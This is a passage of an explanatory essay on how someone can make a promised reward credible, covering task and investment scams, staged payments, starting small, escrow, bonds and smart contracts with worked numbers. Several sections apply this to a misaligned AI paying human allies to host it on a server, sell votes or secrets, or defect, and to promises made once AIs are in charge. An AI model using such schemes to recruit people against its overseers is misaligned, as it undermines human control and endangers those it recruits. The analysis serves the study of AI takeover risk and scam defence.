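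The method is also expensive to use on many people. The sender gives up $1,000 for every recipient, including those who do nothing, so it would lose money unless at least two-thirds of them did a task worth $1,500. And it's hard to do online, because a sender that gave someone half of the password to an account holding $1,000 could keep a copy of the whole password and still empty the account.

### Advances as bait

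In the example so far, the recipient knows which act the sender wants. Many fraudsters pay an advance to prepare for a request they have not mentioned yet.

In a Ponzi scheme, the organiser pays early investors their supposed profits out of investors' money. Suppose ten people invest $1,000 each and receive a "profit" of $100 each after a month. The payouts cost the organiser $1,000 and leave $9,000 of the investors' money. If each investor is impressed enough to put in another $1,000, or persuades a friend to, the payouts bring in ten times what they cost. The investors can also truthfully tell their friends that the scheme has paid them.

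Online task scams do something similar with work. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) describes jobs liking videos or rating products in an app, often in sets of forty. The app shows growing commissions, and many people get small real payouts at first. Later, they have to deposit money to finish the next set and withdraw their supposed earnings. The FTC (2024) estimated from samples of consumer fraud reports that about 20,000 people reported such scams in the first half of 2024, compared with about 5,000 in all of 2023.

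Pitumpe and Rahmati (2026), in *Anansi*, documented these scams by building an automated system that posed as a job seeker. Between April 2025 and January 2026, it got replies from 1,901 scammers. In a typical scam, a supposed recruiter offers $250 to $500 a day for a little remote work. A "trainer" then spends 30 to 60 minutes showing the victim a website that imitates a real business. After the victim completes 20 to 40 product reviews, the website displays earnings, but the victim can't withdraw them until they deposit enough cryptocurrency to reach a minimum balance.

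The scammers return the first small deposits with a "profit". Over weeks or months, they ask for larger amounts, such as $100, $300 and $800 or more. Each returned deposit makes the next one seem safer. Finally, they ask for one large payment and disappear.

Suppose a scammer returns the $100 and the $300 with a 20% profit, then keeps the $800. The victim has received $80 in real gains, and the scammer finishes $720 ahead. The product reviews were worth nothing to the scammer, which paid the $80 to get the $800, so the payment was well below *g*. A victim who judged the offer by the reviews might reasonably wonder why a cheat would pay anything for work of so little value.

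The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,688 complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre about employment fraud of all kinds in 2025, with losses of $362.9 million, or about $14,700 per complaint. A Better Business Bureau study, which BizMagSB summarised, put the median loss from employment scams at about $1,000. The two sets of victims differ, but a few very large losses probably explain much of the gap.

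Investment scams take far more money. Of the $15.9 billion in fraud losses that people reported to the FTC in 2025, $7.9 billion was lost to investment scams, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The FBI's figure for investment fraud is $8.6 billion, including $7.2 billion from cryptocurrency schemes. The FTC and FBI figures probably overlap, and they include scams in which the victim never got anything back.

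In an investment scam, letting the victim withdraw money builds trust in the same way as returning a deposit does in a task scam. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) describes victims who open an account on a fake investment platform, see fake profits and sometimes withdraw a small amount, then trust the platform with more money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), an interview study of the compounds where many such scams originate, found that low-level workers win the victim's trust, then senior operators take over and show the victim early "small wins", often with real withdrawals.

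Some of these payments are made in cryptocurrency, which leaves public records. In *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?*, Griffin and Mei traced small transfers that fit the pattern of scammers building trust. One version of the paper counts over 32,000 a year to exchanges popular with American and European investors, while another counts over 98,000, so the true number is uncertain. The amounts tend to cluster at round numbers such as $100, $200 or $500, according to a passage from the research quoted in *More on Pig Butchering* (DSHR's Blog, 2024).

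Even 98,000 payments of $500 would total $49 million a year, less than 1% of the $7.2 billion that Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different years and places and some payments were larger, but it suggests that this kind of trust is cheap to buy.

According to the FBI, when victims try to withdraw the rest, the scammers charge them "taxes" and fees before vanishing. These charges resemble the demand for $300 before handing over the other halves of the banknotes, except that the money on the screen never existed. The FTC's advice on job offers is never to pay anyone in order to get paid.

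An advance proves little when the recipient will later have to hand over something worth more, such as a deposit, a bank login, a copy of a passport or the password to an employer's network. The recipient should compare the advance with the most valuable thing the sender might eventually ask for, which may have nothing to do with the first task. A sender that pays $50 for each of three harmless errands has spent $150, which is little if the fourth errand is worth $10,000 to it.

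The early payments are still real money, and a recipient who stops before the costly request comes out ahead. The victim in the $800 example would have kept the $80 by refusing the last deposit.

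## Can a reward be paid in stages so that neither side gains by cheating?

A sender can split the task as well as the reward. Suppose the $1,000 task from the email divides into ten equal parts. Each part costs the recipient $20 and is worth $150 to the sender. The sender pays $100 for each part before the recipient starts the next one. The recipient now risks $20 at a time instead of $200. The sender also has a new reason to pay. If it withholds the first $100, the recipient will stop working, and the sender will lose $50 profit on each of the other nine parts, or $450.

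No more work depends on the tenth payment, so a sender that cares only about money will keep the last $100. A recipient who foresees this won't do the tenth part. But then the ninth payment doesn't buy any further work either, so the sender will keep that too, and the recipient won't do the ninth part. The same reasoning applies to every earlier payment, so the recipient won't start. In theory, then, splitting the reward into ten payments doesn't make the sender's promise more credible if both sides know which payment is the last.

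A less calculating recipient, who keeps working as long as the money arrives, would do better. The sender would then profit most by making nine payments and defaulting on the tenth, which leaves the recipient with a gain of $700 instead of $800.

### How people behave near a known end

In *Trust among Strangers*, Ho and Weigelt (2004) studied what people do as a known end approaches. They recruited 386 students in the United States, Singapore and China for an anonymous game in which two players took turns controlling a pot of money. Whoever controlled the pot could either end the game by dividing the money however they liked or double the pot by passing it to the other player. After three passes, the second player had to divide it. Each student played ten times, always with a new partner.

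At ordinary stakes, 72% of first players passed at the first step, and 41% of second players were willing to pass at the second. Of the first players who had passed once, only 20% were willing to pass again at the third step, which would give their partner the final decision. So trust fell toward the end but did not disappear. Players who ended the game at the second or third step kept about 95% of the pot, while those who controlled it at the end kept only 78% on average.

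The results changed when Ho and Weigelt raised the stakes tenfold in three of the Chinese sessions, where students earned about two months of a blue-collar worker's wages. In those sessions, 80% were willing to pass at the third step. They had expected the stakes to make no difference. Three sessions in one country are too few to support a firm conclusion, and because the pot grew at every step, the experiment doesn't show how people respond to instalments that shrink.

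It is also unclear whether people learn to reason backwards. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) compared experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither does. When pairs repeated the game a known number of times, players in one early experiment began cheating sooner as they gained experience, while players in another began later. A reanalysis of data from several experiments confirmed the conflict.

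### When nobody knows which payment is the last

Backward reasoning works only if both sides know in advance which step is the last. Suppose instead that the sender has an endless supply of these $100 jobs, and that after each payment there is a chance θ that the arrangement will end, say because the recipient moves away. By defaulting, the sender saves $100 but gives up the expected profit on future jobs, which is $50 × (1 − θ)/θ. The sender therefore does at least as well by paying if θ is no more than one third. At θ = 10%, it can expect nine more jobs and $450 in profit, much more than the $100 it would save by defaulting.

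Most promisors don't need endless work, though. In *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, Pitchford and Snyder (2004) model the harder case in which only a limited amount of work is worth doing. A seller (here, the recipient) invests a little, a buyer (the promisor) reimburses the seller, and they repeat this until the relationship breaks down, which happens with probability θ after each round. No court can enforce payment, and the promisor keeps the benefit of the work whether or not it pays. If either side cheats, the other stops for good.

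Write *k* for the total work done so far, measured by what it cost the recipient, and *u*(*k*) for its value to the promisor. Pitchford and Snyder look for the arrangement that produces the most total benefit, and show that in it the promisor can simply repay the recipient's costs each round. The promisor then keeps the whole surplus, *u*(*k*) − *k*. After round *t*, it is willing to pay if

expected final surplus from continuing − surplus from stopping now ≥ *k*ₜ − *k*ₜ₋₁.

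The right-hand side is the payment due, so the promisor pays only if it stands to gain at least that much from further work. There can therefore be no known final instalment, because nothing would follow it and the left-hand side would be zero. The instalments must also shrink as the useful work gets done, because the promisor has less to lose if the recipient stops.

In Pitchford and Snyder's numerical example, *u*(*k*) = 2√*k* and θ = 0.1. The ideal amount of work is 1, which gives a surplus of 1. In the best arrangement that the promisor will honour, the first instalment of work is about 0.20, which is worth 0.90 to the promisor. If the promisor refuses to pay for it, it keeps 0.90. If it pays and carries on, its expected surplus is also 0.90, so it gains nothing by cheating. In each later round, the total work *k*ₜ follows from the total in the round before:

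2√*k*ₜ = 0.9 + *k*ₜ₋₁/0.9.

| Round | New work | Total work | Share of ideal surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 81% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 86% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 89% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 91% |
| Limit | – | 0.81 | 99% |

The early instalments provide most of the benefit, so little is lost if the relationship ends soon. On average, the two sides get 90% of the ideal surplus, and this share approaches 100% as θ approaches zero.

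The result shows only that honest payment is possible. The model also allows an outcome in which neither side ever starts, because each expects the other to cheat. The recipient in this example only breaks even, so a promisor would have to offer more to attract anyone.

Small practical costs are a bigger problem. Pitchford and Snyder assume that checking the work and paying for it cost nothing. If every payment carried a $1 fee, the instalments would eventually become too small to be worth the fee. Both sides could work out in advance which payment would be the last, so the deal would unravel.

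### A last payment too small to steal

Martin and Schlag (2020), in *Split it up to Create Incentives*, object that Pitchford and Snyder's solution requires infinitely many instalments and never quite completes the job. They propose a solution with a known end, assuming that at least one player ignores any gain smaller than some amount ε. For example, a promisor might not bother to cheat for $3 because it dislikes breaking its word, would be embarrassed, or sees a small chance of dealing with the recipient again.

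Suppose a promisor offers $1,000 for work priced at $1.50 a unit. Each unit costs the recipient $1 and is worth $2 to the promisor, so the promisor gains about 33 cents on every dollar it pays. Suppose also that ε is $3, meaning the promisor won't default to gain $3 or less.

The schedule has to be worked out from the end. The last payment can be $3, because that is all the promisor would gain by keeping it. If the promisor defaulted on the payment before that, it would also lose the $1 profit on the last batch of work, so that payment can be $4. The one before can be $5.33, since $2.33 of profit is still to come. Going backwards, each payment can be a third larger than the one that follows it. The last *n* payments can therefore add up to

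$9 × [(4/3)ⁿ − 1].

This comes to $889 for 16 payments and $1,188 for 17, so 17 payments are enough. The first only needs to be $111, because the other 16 cover the rest.

| Payments left, including this one | Payment due | Profit still to come | Gain from defaulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | $111 | $296 | none |
| 16 | $224 | $221 | $3 |
| 10 | $40 | $37 | $3 |
| 3 | $5.33 | $2.33 | $3 |
| 2 | $4 | $1 | $3 |
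| 1 | $3 | $0 | $3 |

If all the payments were equal, none could exceed $3, and the promisor would have to make 334 of them. With a less scrupulous promisor that would default for anything over one cent, 37 shrinking payments would still be enough, compared with 100,000 equal ones. But if the promisor would default for any gain at all, no number of payments would work.

The schedule limits how much the promisor can gain by cheating, but the recipient can still lose much more than that. Before the second payment, the recipient has done work that cost them $150. If the promisor then defaults, it gains only $3 compared with completing the deal, but the recipient has a net loss of $113 after counting the profit on the first batch. A recipient who slightly misjudges how large a gain would tempt the promisor to cheat could therefore lose a lot.

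*Finite Horizon Holdup and How to Cross the River* (Martin and Schlag, 2017), an earlier version of this work, also considers a safer schedule. It relies on the promisor's indifference to small gains only for the last payment. Every earlier payment is worth making even for a promisor that cares about every cent. In the $1,000 case, the last payment is still $3, but the one before it can be only $1, the profit on the last batch. Each payment before that is a third larger than the one after it, and the promisor needs 22 payments instead of 17. A completely selfish promisor would do best to cheat only on the last payment, and the recipient would lose $2 of work.

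A safer schedule can require many more rounds when the last bits of work are worth barely more than their price. In an example that uses the same value function as Pitchford and Snyder, 2√*k*, and sets ε to 1% of the total surplus, Martin and Schlag's basic schedule takes 18 rounds and the safer one takes 393.

Other jobs need hardly any splitting, because the work is useless until someone takes an easy final step. In Martin and Schlag's example, a ferryman has no reason to row if the passenger has already paid, and the passenger has no reason to pay after landing. Instead, the ferryman can row across, collect the whole fee while the passenger is still on board, and then let the passenger off. That last step takes almost no effort, so the ferryman has little reason to refuse. Handing over the key to a house works the same way. Martin and Schlag also suggest that someone selling a bicycle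 could send it without the part that holds the handlebars, then post that part once the buyer has paid.

As with the torn banknotes, whoever holds the missing piece could use it to demand more money. The method only ensures that they lose little by keeping the bargain.

### Starting small with someone unknown

Shrinking instalments are designed for a promisor whose motives the recipient already knows. A recipient emailed by a stranger doesn't know whether the stranger is honest, but can test this with a small first job and take on larger ones if the stranger pays.

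*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models a long-term partnership in which each side is unsure about the other. The partners set the stakes together, and each then decides whether to cooperate or betray the other. They start small and learn about each other over time. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* looks at the most efficient arrangements. In these, the stakes also grow over time, and good partners are quickly separated from bad ones. This lets good partners cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at the start.

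The direction reverses because the danger is greatest at different times. A promisor known to be selfish has little left to lose by cheating near the end, so the late payments must be small. If the promisor may or may not be honest, the danger is greatest at the beginning, when the recipient does not yet know which it is. Rising stakes also need a relationship that can last a long time. If both sides know when it will end, the rest of the relationship is worth less after every round, while the temptation to cheat grows with the stakes.

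*Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) tested starting small with 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz. In each round, a student in the recipient's position could trust their partner with nothing, or with a low, medium or high amount. The partner, in the promisor's position, could then repay the trust or default. After every round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing. One in eight promisors was a computer that always repaid, and everybody knew this.

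Depending on the version of the game, 54% to 69% of recipients chose the low amount in the first round. This was sensible, because in the basic version human promisors repaid 59% of recipients who began with the low amount, but only 29% of those who began with the medium amount and 24% with the high one. Recipients who used other strategies earned less than those who started low, raised the stakes only while their partner repaid, and stopped after a default.

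Whether starting small increased the two sides' joint gains depended on how common cheats were. Kartal and colleagues reran each version with only two choices, high trust or none. In the basic version, pairs achieved 33% of the possible joint gains when they could start small and 46% when they could not, because caution delayed profitable cooperation. In the harshest version, where trust paid less and three of the eight promisors were computers that always defaulted, pairs achieved 13% when they could start small and 1% when they could not.

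Unsolicited offers of money are probably more like the harshest version. Recipients in that version gained nothing on average from trusting their partners, even when they could start small. Starting small mainly spared them the losses they suffered when they could choose only high trust or none.

The experiment also gave cheats a reason to reveal themselves early. The game could end at any time, and promisors' payoffs shrank by a third each round, so a gain in the next round was worth only half as much to them as the same gain now. A more patient cheat would be harder to catch. Suppose a sender pays $50 for a test job worth $75 to it, then offers a $1,000 task worth $1,500. A cheat that pays for the test gives up $50 for a chance at $1,500, so it will default on the test only if it thinks the chance that the recipient will do the larger task is below 1 in 30.

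If the next job were worth only $90 to the sender, a cheat would default on the test unless it thought it had at least a 56% chance of reaching that job. Slowly rising stakes therefore expose more cheats than a sudden jump. But if the cheat expects much bigger jobs later, it has a reason to pay for all the small ones, as the task scammers do when they return the first deposits. A recipient might want small jobs at the start to test the promisor and small ones at the end to limit its temptation to cheat, but the prospect of large jobs in the middle gives a cheat more reason to pass the test.

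Other experiments find that starting small can help, even when players know which round is the last. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, had pairs play a prisoner's dilemma twice and varied how much of the total stakes came in each round. Pairs did best when the first round had the smaller stakes. In Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), *Starting Small*, players could choose the split, and learned to make the second round's stakes larger, but not too much larger. They gained more from this split when they had chosen it than when the experimenters imposed it.

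Pure backward reasoning predicts cheating in both rounds, however the stakes are split. A later version, *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018), explains that some people are willing to cooperate if they think their partner is likely to. A small first round lets such people find each other at little risk. It would do little for a recipient whose promisor was not willing to cooperate on those terms.

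Evidence from direct comparisons of rising and falling stakes is less clear. *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust* (Kurzban, Rigdon and Wilson, 2008) compared investments that could only rise with investments that could only fall, unrestricted investments and a single investment, and reported mixed results.

### Votes, disclosures and defections

Splitting the reward does not help unless the act can be split too. Suppose a stranger promises a member of a company's board ten payments of $100 for one vote. If all the payments are due after the vote, the stranger will already have what it wanted and will have no reason to make any of them. If it makes nine of the payments before the vote, it has paid a $900 advance, and the member can keep the money and vote the other way. Pitchford and Snyder warn that investment may be "lumpy", so the parties cannot divide it efficiently into instalments.

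Disclosing a secret is similar. An employee could sell a document one page at a time, but if a single page contains the fact the buyer wants, payments for the other pages won't protect the employee. The ferryman's method can help: the employee could send the whole document in a locked file, collect the money and then send the password, which takes almost no effort to send. But the buyer then has to pay for something it can't inspect, so it has to believe the employee's promise.

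Someone who defects to another side has no small last step to hold back until the reward arrives. An engineer who publicly leaves a company to help its rival cannot return to their old job if the rival fails to pay. The engineer can divide the later work into monthly stages, but loses the old job all at once at the start. If the reward is protection that would arrive only when the struggle is over, the promisor cannot deliver it in stages either.

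Paying in stages suits services that the promisor needs continuously. A misaligned AI that rented a server from a human ally, as Karnofsky imagined, could pay for each month's hosting before the next month began. If the server is worth $800 a month to the AI and the rent is $500, defaulting once saves it $500 but loses it $300 for each further month it would have used the server. The AI therefore has reason to pay if it expects to need the server for at least two more months and can't easily get another.

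The arrangement becomes fragile when the host can foresee its end. If both sides know that the AI will have its own machines by June, the last month's rent is as doubtful as the tenth payment for the ten-part task, and the same backward reasoning applies. The AI may also be the only one that knows the date, in which case it could pay on time until the last month and then default without warning. The host would lose that month's rent, or more if hosting the AI had exposed them to other risks. Pitchford and Snyder's random breakdown doesn't cover this case, because in their model neither side knows which round will be the last.

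A promisor that can replace the recipient has less reason to pay at any stage. In the 17-payment schedule, defaulting on the second payment saves the promisor $224 but costs it $221 in future profit. If it can immediately hire someone else to finish the work on the same terms, it loses none of that profit, and the gain from defaulting rises from $3 to $224. Jobs that anyone can do are usually the easiest to divide into small pieces, but they are also the easiest to find a replacement for.

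The early stages can also weaken the recipient's position. Suppose an employee sells a stranger a harmless-looking internal memo for $50, in breach of their contract. The employee was supposed to keep the stranger honest by threatening to stop work, but now the stranger can threaten to report the sale to the employer. The stranger may then be able to get the next document for nothing, even though it paid for the first one as promised.

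## What do escrow and smart contracts guarantee?

Escrow can help with an act that can't be split, such as a single vote, where payment in stages doesn't. It helps because the promisor gives up the whole reward before the recipient acts, paying it to a third party, the holder, who passes it on once the recipient has done what the two sides agreed.

For the $1,000 task, the sender and the recipient first agree on a holder and on what counts as finished work. The sender deposits $1,000. The recipient confirms with the holder that the money is there and reserved for them, since a sender could show the same money to many people. The recipient then does the task, and the sender checks the work and tells the holder to release the money. If the sender refuses, somebody has to decide who is right.

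The deposit shows that the sender can pay, and the recipient no longer has to rely on the sender choosing to pay. The recipient still has to trust that the holder won't steal the money and that the arbiter of any dispute can recognise finished work. If the recipient is 95% confident in the holder and 90% confident in the arbiter, the chance of payment is about 86%, far above the 20% they need.

Genovese, Loregian and Palombi (2021) describe a simpler version with no judge. Money can leave the vault only when the buyer releases it to the seller. A seller who doesn't deliver isn't paid, and a buyer can't get the money back by refusing to release it, so neither profits by cheating. But once the sender of the email has the finished task, it has lost its $1,000 whether or not it releases the money. It could therefore refuse to release anything until the recipient agrees to send $300 back, as with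 the torn banknotes.

Genovese and colleagues leave spite out of their analysis and suggest that time limits can reduce such problems. But a time limit has to favour one side. If unreleased money goes back to the sender when time runs out, the sender can wait instead of releasing it. If it goes to the recipient, the recipient can skip the task and wait.

Most escrow therefore needs a judge, and judges make mistakes. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, a sender that disputes good work has a 10% chance of getting its $1,000 back. That chance is worth $100 on average, so a selfish sender will dispute every job unless losing a dispute carries a penalty.

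### How escrow helped Taobao

The Chinese company Alibaba opened Taobao, an online marketplace, in May 2003. Taobao had few sales at first because most customers wouldn't pay before they had the goods, and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, worried that buyers and sellers didn't trust each other (TechNode, 2018). Taobao launched Alipay that October. The buyer paid Alipay, Alipay asked the seller to send the goods, and the seller got the money once the buyer confirmed delivery (Beijing Review, 2009).

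Eachnet, which had nearly 90% of this market until then, had tried a kind of insurance instead. It had no secure way to pay online, so a buyer in another city usually sent the money first. From October 2001, Eachnet refunded cheated buyers up to 3,000 yuan per purchase, enough to cover 98% of purchases in full. In September 2002, it cut the limit to 1,000 yuan and made buyers bear the first 100 yuan of each loss.

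Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *More Trusting, Less Trust?*, used this change to study the effects of the refunds. When protection was more generous, sellers got less positive feedback and more official warnings, and the market grew more slowly. They argue that protected buyers will pay higher prices, which attracts cheats more than honest sellers. The refunds compensated buyers but let cheats keep the money, whereas escrow withholds payment from a seller who sends nothing.

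Taobao (2009) reported sales of almost 100 billion yuan ($14.6 billion) for 2008, up 131% from 2007. Alipay had 100 million users by the end of August 2008 and 200 million ten months later, according to China Economic Review.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to escrow. CGAP, an organisation that promotes financial services for poor people, calls escrow a breakthrough for Taobao. But *Why Ebay Lost to Taobao in China*, which draws on interviews with ten users, mainly credits free listings and a built-in chat tool that let buyers question sellers before paying. *Reputation in China's online auction market* (Li, Wu and Xu, 2008) also describes free listings as the main difference between Taobao and Eachnet.

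Taobao was also an easy case for escrow. The Paypers reported that Alipay handled over 700 million yuan a day in July 2009, in 4 million transactions, or about 175 yuan ($26) each. The buyer of a $26 shirt can open the parcel and see whether it is the right one, but it's much harder to judge whether someone has finished a vaguely described $1,000 task.

### When the holder keeps the money

If three days passed on average between payment and release, Alipay would have held about 2.1 billion yuan of other people's money in July 2009. Alipay had good reasons not to take the money. Its parent company, Ant Group, was still building its business on Alipay in 2020, and the authorities knew where to find the people in charge.

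Darknet markets, which sell mostly illegal goods on hidden websites, lack both of these safeguards. The best known, Silk Road, ran from February 2011 until the authorities seized it in October 2013. Most of these markets hold their customers' escrow deposits themselves. Schwartzbach (2020), in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, notes numerous cases in which hackers stole all the deposits or the operators took them and closed the site. Victims could rarely recover anything, and people who lose money in drug deals are unlikely to report it to the police.

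Suppose such a market handles $10 million a month, charges a 5% fee and holds each payment for two weeks. It earns $500,000 a month and holds about $5 million in deposits at any time. If the operators think there is a 10% chance each month that the police will shut them down, they can expect another $4.5 million in fees, so they would make more by taking the deposits. If they think the chance is 5%, they can expect $9.5 million and would make more by staying honest. Customers can't see what the operators expect, and the deposits are largest when the market is busiest and looks most successful.

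A recipient whose task is illegal or breaks their employment contract is in a similar position to a darknet customer. A licensed escrow company would probably refuse to hold the payment, and the recipient may be afraid to sue anyone else who holds it.

A fraudulent sender can also set up a fake escrow service. The FBI's internet crime centre warns of fraudsters who propose escrow to reassure a wary buyer, then direct them to a site that imitates a real service. The buyer pays and receives nothing. The same trick would work on someone offered a task. They would see a page showing $1,000 waiting for them, do the work, and not be paid. They might also be charged a "release fee". A recipient who looks up the company independently and checks its licence with a regulator is much safer than one who follows the sender's link.

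### Bonds

A promisor can also put up a bond, which it forfeits if it defaults. Economists often call such a bond a hostage. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) studied how hostages can support trade and distinguished them from threats that firms use against rivals. In Schelling's kidnapping example, the prisoner's shameful confession is also a hostage.

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) shows that a bond makes a promise credible if the promisor would lose more by forfeiting it than it would gain by defaulting. The sender of the email would gain $1,000 by defaulting, so its bond must be worth more than that. A sender with this much money could put the reward in escrow instead. Bonds are therefore most useful when the promisor can't deposit what it has promised, such as silence or protection.

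Unlike most of the signals and advances in earlier sections, a bond works even when the promisor is dishonest. It makes keeping the promise more profitable than breaking it for any promisor that cares about the bond, so it doesn't have to reveal whether the promisor is honest.

A bond can be too large, however. Suppose an honest payment has a 5% chance of failing by accident, say because a bank blocks it, and the sender then loses its bond. A $10,000 bond would cost an honest sender $500 on average, which is its entire profit on the task.

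It also matters who gets a forfeited bond. If the recipient gets it, they are partly protected against loss, and Raub reports that compensation of this kind strongly increased trust in experiments. But the recipient then has a reason to claim falsely that the promisor defaulted. Williamson's answer is to use a bond that is valuable to the promisor but nearly worthless to the recipient. Parisi (2017) explains this with the story of a besieged king who must give up one of his two daughters as a hostage and sends the uglier one, so that his enemies are less tempted to keep her.

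Parisi adds that the taker may find it hard to tell how much the giver values the hostage. This would be a serious problem with a misaligned AI, because people may have little idea what it would hate to lose. Even with money, they can't be sure how much the AI would mind losing it if the AI stole it.

A bond also needs a trustworthy holder. In notes on Williamson's paper, one reader dismisses its whole argument because whoever holds the hostages will do what suits them when the time comes. This is a fair warning about bonds that the recipient holds, but it goes too far as a general objection, since an independent holder may have no interest in keeping the bond.

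A reputation can serve as a bond that nobody has to hold. Taobao encouraged sellers to form coalitions, in which one member's fraud would damage every member's reputation. Li and colleagues collected 364 observations of listings for the same game card and found that coalition members sold more than other sellers, even after allowing for their individual ratings. An unknown sender has no such group to vouch for it.

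### Two deposits and no holder

A smart contract can replace the escrow holder. It is a program on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly, and it holds funds and pays them out by fixed rules. If the program lets nobody withdraw the deposits early, no operator can steal them.

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma*, designed an escrow smart contract for selling a digital file. The buyer promises to pay, and the seller, who receives that promise, has to deliver the file. Both put down a deposit in addition to the price the buyer pays. Two-sided guarantees are old, and the paper cites Julius Caesar's account of Belgic tribes that exchanged hostages when they allied against Rome.

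The seller publishes the price and the file's hash, a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone altered the file, and pays in a deposit. The buyer then pays in the price and a deposit of its own, and the seller sends the encrypted file. The buyer decrypts it, computes its hash and compares that with the published one. If they match, the buyer should accept, and the program then pays the seller and returns both deposits. If the buyer complains, it has to submit what the seller sent, and the program checks the hash itself.

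Suppose the price is $1,000, the file is worth $1,500 to the buyer, and each deposit is $300. The table shows the outcome of each path, excluding the seller's cost of making the file.

| Seller sends | Buyer's response | Seller's result | Buyer's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right file | Accepts | +$1,000 | +$500 |
| Right file | Complains falsely | +$1,000 | +$200 |
| Right file | Never responds | −$300 | +$200 |
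| Wrong file | Proves it | −$300 | $0 |
| Unreadable data | Submits it | −$300 | −$1,300 |

The analysis works backwards from the buyer's decision. A buyer with the right file gains $500 by accepting and only $200 by doing anything else, so it accepts. A seller who foresees this gains $1,000 by sending the right file and loses $300 by sending anything else. Honesty is therefore the best choice for both, and Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari prove that this is true for any deposit above zero.

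The last row shows what an honest buyer can still lose. The program can't determine whether the seller sent unreadable data or the buyer made it up, so it destroys both deposits and the price. A seller willing to lose $300 can therefore cost the buyer $1,300. A buyer could also threaten never to respond unless the seller sends back $500. Carrying out the threat would cost the buyer $300 and the seller $1,300. A purely selfish buyer would be bluffing, but the seller can't be sure the buyer is purely selfish. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover people who will pay to hurt someone. Larger deposits make hurting someone more expensive, but they also keep out people who can't afford them.

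The design also assumes that fees are negligible and that the buyer already knows the hash of the file it wants. The second assumption fails when an employee sells a secret document. The buyer can check that it received the file with the published hash, but not that this file contains the secret. According to the paper, the problem becomes much harder if the buyer can't verify the goods, and may be impossible to solve without a trusted third party.

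Recipients of unsolicited offers also have reason to hesitate because they would have to pay $300 into a stranger's program before earning anything, just as victims of task scams pay deposits to unlock their earnings. Someone who can't read the program can't easily tell such an offer from a scam.

### Betting on the arbiter

Most tasks don't produce a file with a known hash. For physical goods and services, Schwartzbach proposes a contract in which an arbiter settles disputes and both sides have to bet on the outcome.

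For the $1,000 task, the sender locks the price in the contract and the recipient does the work. If the sender doesn't dispute the work, the contract releases the money without involving the arbiter. If the sender claims that the work never arrived, it must add a wager, which the recipient can either match or give up. If the recipient gives up, the sender gets everything back. If the recipient matches the wager, both submit evidence. The winner gets the $1,000 and their own wager back, and the loser's wager pays the arbiter.

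Write *x* for the price, *λ* for the wager and *γ* for the chance that the arbiter rules for the wrong side. A recipient who did nothing but contests the dispute anyway wins *x* with probability *γ* and loses *λ* otherwise. They will give up if *xγ* is less than *λ*(1 − *γ*). An honest recipient wins *x* with probability 1 − *γ* and loses *λ* otherwise, so they will contest if *x*(1 − *γ*) is more than *λγ*. Together, these conditions require

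*xγ*/(1 − *γ*) < *λ* < *x*(1 − *γ*)/*γ*.

The wager must be large enough that cheats won't gamble on a mistake, but small enough that honest people still dare to defend themselves. The lower limit also stops the sender from disputing good work.

| Arbiter's error rate | Wager must be above | Wager must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $111 | $9,000 |
| 25% | $333 | $3,000 |
| 40% | $667 | $1,500 |
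| 50% | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A wager equal to the price makes honesty the better choice for both sides whenever the arbiter is right more than half the time. Schwartzbach shows that at exactly 50%, neither side does better or worse by being honest.

The model assumes both sides can afford the wager. A recipient who has just done $200 of work for a stranger may not have $1,000 to defend their claim, and if they don't match the wager, they lose by default. A sender that suspects this can dispute good work at little risk.

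Schwartzbach also points out that people can't stay anonymous while submitting evidence that contains personal information, so a fully anonymous version has to use the coin toss. For example, an employee who leaked a document would have to choose between proving it to an arbiter and staying anonymous.

It is also unclear where a reliable arbiter would come from. Jurors chosen at random have no reason to study the evidence, since guessing takes less effort. Kleros, an arbitration service built on the Ethereum blockchain, rewards jurors who vote with the majority and penalises the rest, in the hope that each will expect the others to vote truthfully and so do the same. Schwartzbach noted in 2020 that nobody had measured how often Kleros juries were wrong.

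Fees limit how small a job's instalments can be. If the wager equals the price *x*, the contract works only if the fee for each step is less than *x*(1 − 2*γ*), where *γ* is the error rate. At a 40% error rate, the fee must be below $200 for the whole $1,000 task, but below $20 for a $100 instalment.

### What a program can't check

A smart contract can assure a recipient that a certain sum is locked and a certain rule will run. Genovese and colleagues point out that a blockchain lets anyone verify a payment made on it, but not the arrival of a parcel.

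A smart contract needs an oracle, a source that reports what happened, to act on anything outside the blockchain. For example, a contract that pays a board member for their vote needs an oracle to report how they voted. If the promisor runs the oracle, it can falsely report that the member voted the wrong way and take its money back. The board member then has to trust the promisor's word again, even though the money is locked.

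Even an honest oracle can only report what someone can measure. It could confirm that a file arrived before Friday, but it would struggle to judge whether a report is well argued or a wall is well built. A contract also can't protect anyone from violence or prison. At most, it can pay compensation if an oracle reports that the protection failed, which may be of little use to someone in prison. Nobody could write a usable rule for a promise as vague as "better" treatment once AIs are in charge.

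Such long-term promises also depend on the blockchain remaining secure and incorruptible, which Schwartzbach assumes. That assumption may be reasonable for a payment due next week, but it is much less so for a reward due after a misaligned AI has gained great power, since the AI might by then control the oracle or enough of the computers that keep the record.

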